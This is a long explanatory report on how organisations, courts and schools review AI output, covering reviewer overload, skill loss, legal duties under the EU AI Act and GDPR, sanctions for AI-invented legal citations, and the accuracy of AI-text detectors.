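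### Limiting output or testing understanding

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that institutions should cap the amount of material they accept for review, because hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. If the work grows by a fixed percentage each year and reviewing capacity grows by a fixed amount, the work eventually overtakes capacity. When capacity is otherwise constant, multiplying it by k buys

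ln(k) ÷ ln(1 + g)

years, where g is the annual growth of the work. At 30% growth, an institution that doubles its reviewers gains 2.6 years.

An institution may not realise that its reviewers are overloaded, because it only sees the errors that somebody catches. Suppose reviewers have time to read 1,000 drafts properly, and they catch 40 of the 100 errors. If the number of drafts triples and their time doesn't, they will still catch about 40 errors, so the records will look the same, but they will miss 260 errors instead of 60. Naito cites evidence that time pressure lowers the quality of review. After a promotion that gave them less time for each application, patent examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

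Naito's design is for institutions that must accept work from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Under the proposal, the office would score each application by things it can count, such as pages, claims and citations, so nobody would have to judge the content before deciding whether to admit it. The office would cap the total score for each period and make heavy users wait. Naito acknowledges that waiting could be unfair to someone with an urgent and legitimate case. In a simulation with assumed values, the design delayed overload by a median of three years, and Naito describes it as a way to gain time, "not a permanent remedy".

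An organisation that runs its own AI has an easier task, because it controls how much the AI produces. A support desk could stop the system from drafting more replies than staff can read, although students would then wait longer. The software company, by contrast, had a target that rewarded higher output. He and his colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how much of the output is reviewed and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reader.

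In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing people's understanding at AI laboratories instead of limiting what AI produces. Some laboratory staff already say they have lost track of the work. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises they have "no idea" what has been going on. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen.

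In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it, as in the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Those people can't use AI during the meeting. Together, they must thoroughly understand the design and how it behaves, and be familiar with the main findings. They don't have to explain aspects of a model's internals that nobody in the field can explain. If they fail, they must stop that work and hold any release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. Repeated failures can force the laboratory to withdraw releases.

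Such audits need far less expert time than reading everything, because the auditors only take samples. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to check more carefully when they know that someone may question them, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable showed less automation bias. But a team could understand its design well enough to explain it perfectly and still have missed the one line that is wrong. At the support desk, a manager could check both understanding and verification by picking an approved visa reply each week and asking the employee where the deadline came from.

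### Skills that fade without practice

Capping output gives reviewers time, but they also have to know what a good result looks like. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Without routine practice, operators need more training than before to be ready for the rare emergency, even though automation seems to require less skill.

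Someone who reads AI drafts all day is somewhat better placed than Bainbridge's operator, because she sees every case and has to form some view of it. But she still gets little practice at finding the facts or deciding what a reply should say.

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection system. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

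A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirming because it comes from one before-and-after comparison. Marking suspicious areas on a video, as this system did, is also quite different from drafting text.

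Losing skill may be acceptable when the AI is always there. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, which Sánchez also reviews, AI assistance raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A patient might reasonably prefer a doctor with AI and weaker unaided skills to one with undiminished skills and no AI. Losing skill is harder to accept in human oversight, because a reviewer has to notice what the AI missed without the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how well doctors caught the system's mistakes.

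### Learning with the answers at hand

People who use AI while they are still learning a skill may never acquire it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey mathematics problems to practise. Some used an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest had only their usual materials. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, and students with the hints did 127% better. All of them then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had received hints did about as well.

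Each exam came right after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the harm lasts. But it is good evidence that the design of the tool matters, at least for teenagers learning school mathematics, because the researchers rather than the students decided who got hints and who got answers.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers worked on tasks using a programming library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without one averaged 67%, and the AI users did not finish the tasks significantly faster. They did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, as Bodkin and colleagues note, and code reviewers depend on all three skills.

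The trial was small and lasted a single session, and a quiz on the same day is weak evidence of an engineer's skill after a year. Screen recordings suggested that people who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than people who had it do the work. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

Other trials disagree about whether AI harms learning overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both, people who used AI to get finished work did worse than people who used it for explanations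 or hints. Employers who want new staff to become reviewers could therefore try giving them a tool that offers explanations or hints but not answers, though most employers buy AI to get answers faster.

### When checking requires the full skill

None of this would matter much if people could check work they couldn't do themselves. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) considers when they can, using university mathematics as an example. Some checks take little work and have a clear end point. A student who can't integrate a function can still check the AI's answer by differentiating it, which is much easier, and seeing whether she gets the original function back.

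Other checks require nearly as much competence as the work itself. If an AI system models how flu spreads through a hall of residence, the student has to judge whether the model's assumptions suit the disease and the building, which she can't do with a quick calculation. Osano proposes that students learn to do a kind of work before they delegate it, and that they delegate only as much as they can verify independently.

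Calculators are the obvious counterexample, since on the whole they didn't destroy mathematical competence, despite teachers' fears. Osano replies that this was because of two conditions. Students learned the basics first, and a calculator could take over only one part of the work. It couldn't formulate a problem or write a proof, so students still had to learn how. A chatbot offers something plausible for every part and gives a beginner no sign of where its competence ends.

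Osano offers no new data for this argument and leaves open whether people must do the work first or whether mathematics teachers have just always taught it that way. The earlier experiment with Python programmers fits the argument, since the more skilled ones resolved more silent errors. But even they missed many, so skill alone is not enough. People can also often judge what they can't make. An employee who writes stiff letters may see at once that a draft is cold, but she is much less likely to notice that it should have mentioned a hardship fund she has never dealt with.

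If Osano is right, the checks that need little expertise, such as looking up a visa deadline, are also the easiest to automate. That would leave people with the checks that need expertise, while AI is taking over much of the work through which they used to gain it.

### Where future reviewers come from

Expertise builds up through years of routine work, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs also stops producing the people who could later check the automation. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Tate and Yang add that when overloaded experts resign, their replacements may be junior colleagues who are more willing to trust AI output and approve it quickly.

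The effect would take years to appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has 100 expert reviewers, that five retire each year, and that training a replacement takes eight years. If the firm cuts recruitment from five a year to two, it will still have 100 reviewers eight years later. After that it will lose three a year. If managers restore recruitment when they first notice the shortage, the losses will continue for another eight years, leaving the firm with 76 reviewers. A firm also has little reason to pay for training if its competitors can hire the people it trains.

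The evidence that AI is already removing entry-level programming jobs is at most suggestive. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, quotes the co-founder of a programming school, who said AI's effect on entry-level coding jobs had made the business unviable. Enrolment at another school, Epicodus, fell by more than 75% in a year, but the school did not publicly blame AI. At the software company, AI raised output by similar amounts across engineering grades, so firms may still find junior engineers worth hiring.

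Experts may also help to replace themselves. When a support employee corrects a draft, the supplier could use her correction to train the next version of the system. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". It reduces the demand for experts, but it should also reduce the number of errors they need to catch. Catalini and colleagues also suggest that AI could speed up training by giving people simulated cases to practise on, which might cut eight years to four.

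### The same facts on both sides

People who see human oversight as a permanent requirement can treat these problems as fixable and argue that organisations should produce less or hire more reviewers when the workload is too high. To keep skills from fading, staff should regularly do the work without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and firms should keep recruiting juniors even when AI could do their tasks more cheaply. These measures cost money and slow the work down, so their defenders need to show that reviewers would then catch enough errors to justify the expense, which none of the studies of workload or skill measured.

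People who hold the temporary view take the same facts as evidence that human review can't last. The software company moved most of its review to automation within months, with no visible jump in reversed changes. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that an automatic check blocked. If review takes rare expertise and fewer people are acquiring it, human review will become more expensive and less effective every year.

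That reasoning is stronger on the decline of review than on what should replace it. Even where people fail at review, software may also do it badly. Naito points out that growing volume can also cancel out the gains from better AI. Output at the software company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the error rate would have to fall by about two-thirds to keep the number of errors constant. The company's developers each undid about 1.4 times as many changes as before, even though the share of changes undone stayed flat.

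The prediction that human review will end can also be self-fulfilling. A firm that expects to stop reviewing in five years has no reason to recruit people who will take eight years to train. By the time it learns whether the automatic checks were good enough, it may have nobody left who could review the code. The firm could find out sooner by having experienced engineers read a random sample of the code that no person reviewed and comparing the faults they find with those in human-reviewed code. It would need to do this while it still employs enough of these engineers.

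## Who answers for AI output in law

A firm that stops reviewing its AI system's output can still be legally responsible for it. The law assigns that responsibility in two main ways. A duty to review requires a person to examine or supervise the output, and a court or regulator can penalise whoever neglects that duty. Liability for results makes somebody pay for the harm a bad output causes, regardless of how they chose to check it. Both can close the responsibility gap in law by establishing who must answer for the output, but they differ greatly in how much of the checking they let software do.

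### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. At a university in the EU, a system that ranked applicants for admission would be high-risk, but one that drafted support-desk replies about opening hours would not.

Under the Act's rule on human oversight, the text of which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

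- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A separate article tells deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

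None of this requires a person to approve every output, so someone on the loop could meet the standard. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control if it would be disproportionate, although a false match can do serious harm in those settings.

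The AI Act's mention of automation bias is unusual for a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of it, but much of the bias depends on the workplace, which the deployer controls. Awareness may also be a weak protection, since bad advice still misled the doctors in Qazi's trial, who had been trained in AI.

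A provider might therefore satisfy the awareness requirement with a warning and some training, even if overseers still missed most errors. The requirement that oversight be effective gives a regulator grounds to object, but the article sets no minimum catch rate and provides no method for measuring one.

The duties for most high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write detailed compliance standards. Those standards could define what effective oversight means in practice.

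### A reviewer or a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required organisations to label AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or public services. They can omit the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission (2026) set a fairly demanding standard for this exemption in its July guidelines. Someone who knows the subject must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, a cursory approval or an automated review isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. Readers should also be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. The guidelines are the Commission's reading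 of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it differently.

Under this rule, an AI judge clearly does not count as a reviewer, however accurate it is. But publishers don't have to employ a human reviewer, because they can skip review and label the text instead. The exemption from labelling also rests on the assumption that review works. If an editor checks the facts but misses a silent error, the text can still be published without a label, and readers get less warning than if nobody had reviewed it.

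Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Employees who act under an organisation's instructions are not deployers in their own right, according to the same page. A fine would therefore fall on the publisher rather than a junior editor, which makes her less likely to take the blame for AI failures she had little control over. This labelling rule doesn't cover the support desk's replies to individual students because private correspondence isn't published.

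### Whether a person really decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on her consent, she still has the right to have a human intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision.

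The word "solely" creates the loophole that Green described, in which an agency has an employee click "approve". The Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

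The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If it had treated the lender as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling therefore places duties on the company that produces a score, even when a person at another company formally makes the decision.

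The ruling's test is based on what happens in practice, not on the job description of whoever signs the form. Suppose a university's AI system recommends which students should get hardship money, and an employee follows 99% of its recommendations. The system may in effect be making the decisions, or it may be right 99% of the time and she may be checking every case carefully. Under guidelines from European data protection regulators, the person should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Planting a few wrong recommendations to see whether she catches them would give better evidence than either her job description or her approval rate.

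Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as a right to human intervention. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a British university would face much the same question about its employee.

Article 22 fits the argument from legitimacy well, because it protects people from significant automated decisions even when the machine is accurate. It gives much less support to general review of AI output, since an error such as a wrong answer about opening hours has no legal effect on anyone.

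### Lawyers and invented cases

The law is strictest about review of AI output when the reviewer is a lawyer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) as the first high-profile case in which a lawyer relied on invented legal authority in a brief. Lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

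Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge penalized the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers and for then defending the false cases instead of correcting the record.

The American Bar Association set out a general duty of verification in 2024, in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators often follow the association's model rules. It warns that a lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may be failing to represent the client competently. How much verification is appropriate "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", in the words quoted by Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. (GAI is the opinion's abbreviation for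 generative AI.)

For some work, the opinion lets lawyers test a tool instead of reading everything. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller sample against the contracts and found them accurate. Few other legal standards let evidence about error rates replace individual review. The opinion doesn't specify how large the sample should be. Even if she finds no mistakes in 100 summaries, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the rest are wrong.

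The opinion allows no such shortcut for court filings. Lawyers must review the output, including every citation, before they submit it.

English judges reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 in *Ayinde*, which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute with a London council. In the other, a claim for £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

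*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases of AI hallucination in the UK by late October 2026. That summer, the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, apologised to the High Court for citing two invented cases in extradition appeals, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*, which summarises Guardian reporting.

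### What the count of cases measures

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction.

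The database also can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, since nobody knows how many such filings there are. Every entry is an error that the filer missed and somebody else caught. The database leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors that no court noticed.

The trend is also unclear. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research showing that cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Both could be true if the number peaked early in the year. If the fall is real, lawyers may be checking more carefully, AI may be inventing fewer cases, or judges may have stopped commenting on every instance.

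Even if AI invented fewer cases, errors that are harder to spot would remain. Legal Reader describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were citations of cases that don't exist and 26% misdescribed real ones. As with scientific papers, a program that looks up citations would find the nonexistent cases but not the misdescriptions.

### Three rounds of AI review

*Flycatcher*, a trademark case in New York, shows how courts respond when a lawyer leaves the checking to AI. One of the defence lawyer's briefs cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. He said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. He filed two more documents with false citations after the court began asking about that brief.

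In February 2026, Judge Failla entered judgment without a trial against the client of a lawyer who had submitted false citations. On 9 October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had uncovered them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). She did not object to using AI for research and writing. But she wrote that even if she believed his whole account, he would have broken Rule 11, a federal rule on court filings, "by submitting cases without reading them".

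The facts of *Flycatcher* also support the case for better automation. A simple program that looked up each citation in a legal database would probably have caught the 14 missing cases, which three rounds of AI review had not. But under Judge Failla's reasoning, a lawyer who used a perfect citation checker and read nothing would still be in breach. A court would rarely find out unless something else went wrong, so the duty to read is mostly enforced after bad results.

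Penalties vary widely even for clear breaches. A week before the *Flycatcher* award, a federal judge in Brooklyn found that another lawyer had broken Rule 11 by citing an invented case, but she imposed no sanction. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that sanctions under the rule are discretionary and must go no further than deterrence requires. The lawyer in the Brooklyn case had withdrawn the citation when challenged, and a magistrate judge had already warned him about future mistakes.

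It seems fair to blame lawyers in these cases, but not a support employee who approves hundreds of replies an hour. A lawyer chooses whether to use AI, can usually look up a citation in minutes, and can refuse to sign. In court, the opposing lawyer also reviews the work and has a strong reason to find mistakes, and Judge Failla's award paid the opposing lawyer for doing so. A student who gets a wrong visa deadline from a university has no opponent checking the reply, and she may believe it until the real deadline has passed.

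### A promise from a chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. The airline refused to refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt, a passenger, about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that Moffatt didn't have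 to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page, because he had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

No employee had reviewed the answer, but that did not change who had to pay. The case is a limited precedent because this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot was probably scripted, since Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT became available, but the reasoning applies at least as well to generative AI. Willison (2026) quotes a similar argument that a company would be liable for mistakes in summaries written by people it hired, so excusing mistakes in AI-written summaries would reward it for replacing those people.

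The tribunal in *Moffatt* found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A firm with better evidence of care might escape liability for the same wrong answer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, comes closer to pure liability for results. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt.

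### Which approach would let software do the checking

These rules leave very different amounts of room for automatic review.

| Rule | Who usually answers | Whether software could do all the checking |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider and deployer | No, but people need not approve each output |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Publisher | Yes, if the publisher labels the text |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the decision, including the maker of a score that others rely on heavily | Only under an exception, usually with a person available on request |
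| Rule 11 | The lawyer who signs | No |
| Negligence, as in *Moffatt* | The firm | Yes, if a court accepts that as reasonable care |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer | Yes |

A duty to review AI output makes the view that human oversight is permanent into law for the work it covers. Even if AI became more accurate than any lawyer, American lawyers would still have to read the cases they cite until the rule changed. Liability for results fits the view that oversight is temporary, because a firm can drop human review once another safeguard prevents harm more cheaply.

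In an invented example of that choice, 20 of 1,000 replies are wrong and each error costs £300. A human reviewer catches 10 of the errors and costs £1,000, while an automatic check catches 8 and costs £10.

With the human reviewer alone, the firm spends £1,000 on checking and £3,000 on the errors she misses. With the automatic check alone, it spends £10 on checking and £3,600 on missed errors, which is £390 less in total. Adding her review after the automatic check is worthwhile only if she catches at least 4 of the 12 remaining errors. Under a duty to review, the firm would have to employ her even if she caught fewer.

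The comparison assumes that the firm pays for its errors. But many people won't claim, because they don't know the advice was wrong or because the sum is too small to be worth the trouble. A regulator can enforce a duty of review before anyone has been hurt. The duty also suits decisions such as refusing hardship money, where the student may be owed a hearing as well as compensation.

Negligence law also encourages human review indirectly. A firm that must show reasonable care may find it easier to point to an employee who approves every reply than to defend an automatic check that the court doesn't understand. If judges accept her presence as evidence of care without asking how many errors she catches, firms will keep her for their legal defence, which is close to what the false-assurance view predicts.

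### Policies and proof

Courts have begun to consider the organisation as well as the individual who made the mistake, but they differ in what they expect the organisation to show. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who filed quotations that didn't exist. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm.

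That may well have been the right result, since a firm can't easily stop a determined colleague from cutting corners. But the policy and training didn't prevent the error, and they are weak evidence that the firm's other filings are sound. The judges in *Ayinde* were more sceptical, saying that guidance alone was not enough and that in future cases they would ask whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical and effective measures.

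The AI Act could go further, because its standards are still being written. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias. The standards could also require a provider or deployer to plant serious errors and report how many its overseers catch under normal working conditions. Without such requirements, McClune (2026) has a fair complaint in *AI's human in the loop means you* that companies must appoint an overseer but are not told exactly how to comply. Many will probably choose what is easiest to document, such as a named person, a training certificate and a log of approvals. A support desk could have all three in order even if its reviewer catches almost no errors.

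## How schools and universities check whose work it is

It hardly matters to a student whether an employee or an AI system wrote a correct reply from the support desk, but it matters a great deal who wrote her essay, because the university sets essays only to find out what she can do. An essay written by a chatbot is no evidence of that, even if every sentence is accurate. More reliable AI makes this problem worse, because the better the chatbot's essay is, the more the marker will overestimate her ability.

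Schools and universities therefore have to check that students' work is their own and, separately, review the output of any AI that staff use for marking or feedback. The usual questions about how often the AI makes errors and how often reviewers catch them apply to that review.

### What detectors get right and wrong

An AI-text detector scores a piece of writing on how likely it is to be AI-generated and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, since language models tend to produce predictable text. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer honest students but misses more AI writing.

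Early detectors often mistook the work of people writing in a second language for AI output. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, through seven detectors. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-generated, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because people use a narrower range of words in a second language, which makes their prose more predictable.

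The leading commercial detectors now do much better on ordinary human prose. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT and on passages by three recent models. Some of the prompts for the AI passages were simple, while others included five samples of an author's work and asked the model to imitate the style.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
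|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI writing missed, simple prompt | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| AI writing missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |

For scientific writing, the detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations. A student could have a chatbot imitate her own writing by pasting in a few of her old essays.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, had found similar results with 1,992 human passages and the same number from each of four AI models. Pangram flagged less than 1% of the human writing as AI-generated in every genre, and the other two commercial detectors flagged at most 2.4%. An older open-source detector flagged 31% to 78%, depending on the genre. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit each genre, so the figures show the detectors at their best.

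Zero false positives in 495 passages is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or as many as 600 false flags in 100,000 honest essays. The passages Epoch tested were also by well-known writers, and students who write in a second language may fare worse. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested a range of detectors on pre-ChatGPT academic writing by non-native speakers and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. A university that buys the wrong detector could still repeat the failures of 2023.

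The number of honest students falsely flagged also depends on how staff read a detector's results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely gave a plain "AI" label to admissions essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and also counted essays labelled "mixed". The rates rose again for whole applications, because each contained several essays. The risk also accumulates over a degree. If each honest essay has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, a student who hands in 24 essays has a 21% chance of at least one false flag.

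### Why a flag proves little by itself

The chance that a flagged student is honest depends on the detector, how many students cheat, and how well they hide it. Here is an invented example with 10,000 essays and a detector that flags 1% of human-written essays.

| | 10% AI-written, detector catches 90% | 2% AI-written, detector catches 90% | 10% AI-written and disguised, detector catches 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
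| AI-written essays flagged | 900 | 180 | 40 |
| Honest essays flagged | 90 | 98 | 90 |
| Share of flagged essays that are honest | 9% | 35% | 69% |

A detector is much more useful for checking an existing suspicion. If teachers run it only on 1,000 essays they already doubt, and half are AI-written, it flags 450 AI-written essays and 5 human-written ones. The benefit is smaller if the teacher and the detector are reacting to the same stiff, predictable prose.

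The 4% in the table is close to a real result. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts and had an AI model polish them or write new ones from the articles. They then ran these abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. Pangram and GPTZero flagged less than 4% of the rewritten versions. Before that rewriting, Pangram had flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that the model had only polished, and GPTZero had flagged 38% to 49%.

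So the detectors were far more likely to flag a student who had her own work polished than one who disguised work she hadn't written. Many universities allow polishing but forbid students from submitting work they didn't write. The polishing in this experiment went beyond correcting grammar, though, and a strict teacher might object to it. Other humanizers may also work less well. Jabarian and Imas tried a different one a year earlier, and Pangram still caught most of the AI writing. Detectors and humanizers change often, so tests of them quickly go out of date.

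Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts, as published, but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. They associate high scores with long and academic words, and warn that humanities students may face more false flags. That is possible, but AI use in the recent abstracts seems a more likely explanation, because neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when theologians presumably also used long words.

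A student also has little evidence to use when she disputes an AI detector's score. If a plagiarism checker finds copied text, her teacher can compare her essay with the original, but an AI detector provides no original, so she has to find some other way to show that she wrote the essay.

Bergin (2025) reported that Australian Catholic University used AI technology to accuse about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024, many of whom had done nothing wrong. About 90% of the cases concerned AI use, according to NDTV, and students had to prove their innocence. One nursing student waited six months for an outcome, with her results withheld while she was applying for jobs. The university called the figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals, according to Y94's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* (2025).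 It stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. These figures don't show how often the detector was wrong, because the university may have dismissed some correct accusations and upheld some false ones.

### Teachers who know the student

British schools rely mainly on teachers to check whose work it is. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main exam boards, sets the rules for coursework. Under JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), students sign a declaration that the work is their own, and teachers may submit it only if they are confident that this is true. If a teacher has doubts, the school has to investigate.

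JCQ advises teachers to compare the work with what the student has written in class and to look for signs of AI use, such as American spelling, references that nobody can find, or a lack of local knowledge where the task calls for it. Teachers may use detectors as part of the evidence, but JCQ wants them to consider everything available and warns that detectors' accuracy varies with factors such as the student's command of English.

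In one real case from the document, a history teacher noticed that parts of two students' A-level coursework didn't match the rest or their usual writing. The school ran detection software, and both students admitted using ChatGPT. The exam board disqualified one, who claimed to have handed in an AI-generated guideline by accident, and gave the other no marks for the coursework.

Somebody caught these cases, so they don't show how many others go undetected. The best-known test of that comes from Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), they submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised exams in five undergraduate psychology modules, under the names of invented students. The markers, who did not know about the test, raised no concerns about 94% of these submissions. The AI's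 grades averaged about half a grade boundary higher than real students' grades.

That is a very low catch rate, but the markers had no reason to be suspicious and no earlier work by these students to compare. A schoolteacher who has read someone's essays for two years should do better. But Scarfe's team submitted the answers unedited, whereas a careful cheat would add mistakes of her own, and newer models can imitate her style. A teacher who relies on familiarity may also suspect a student who has suddenly improved through hard work.

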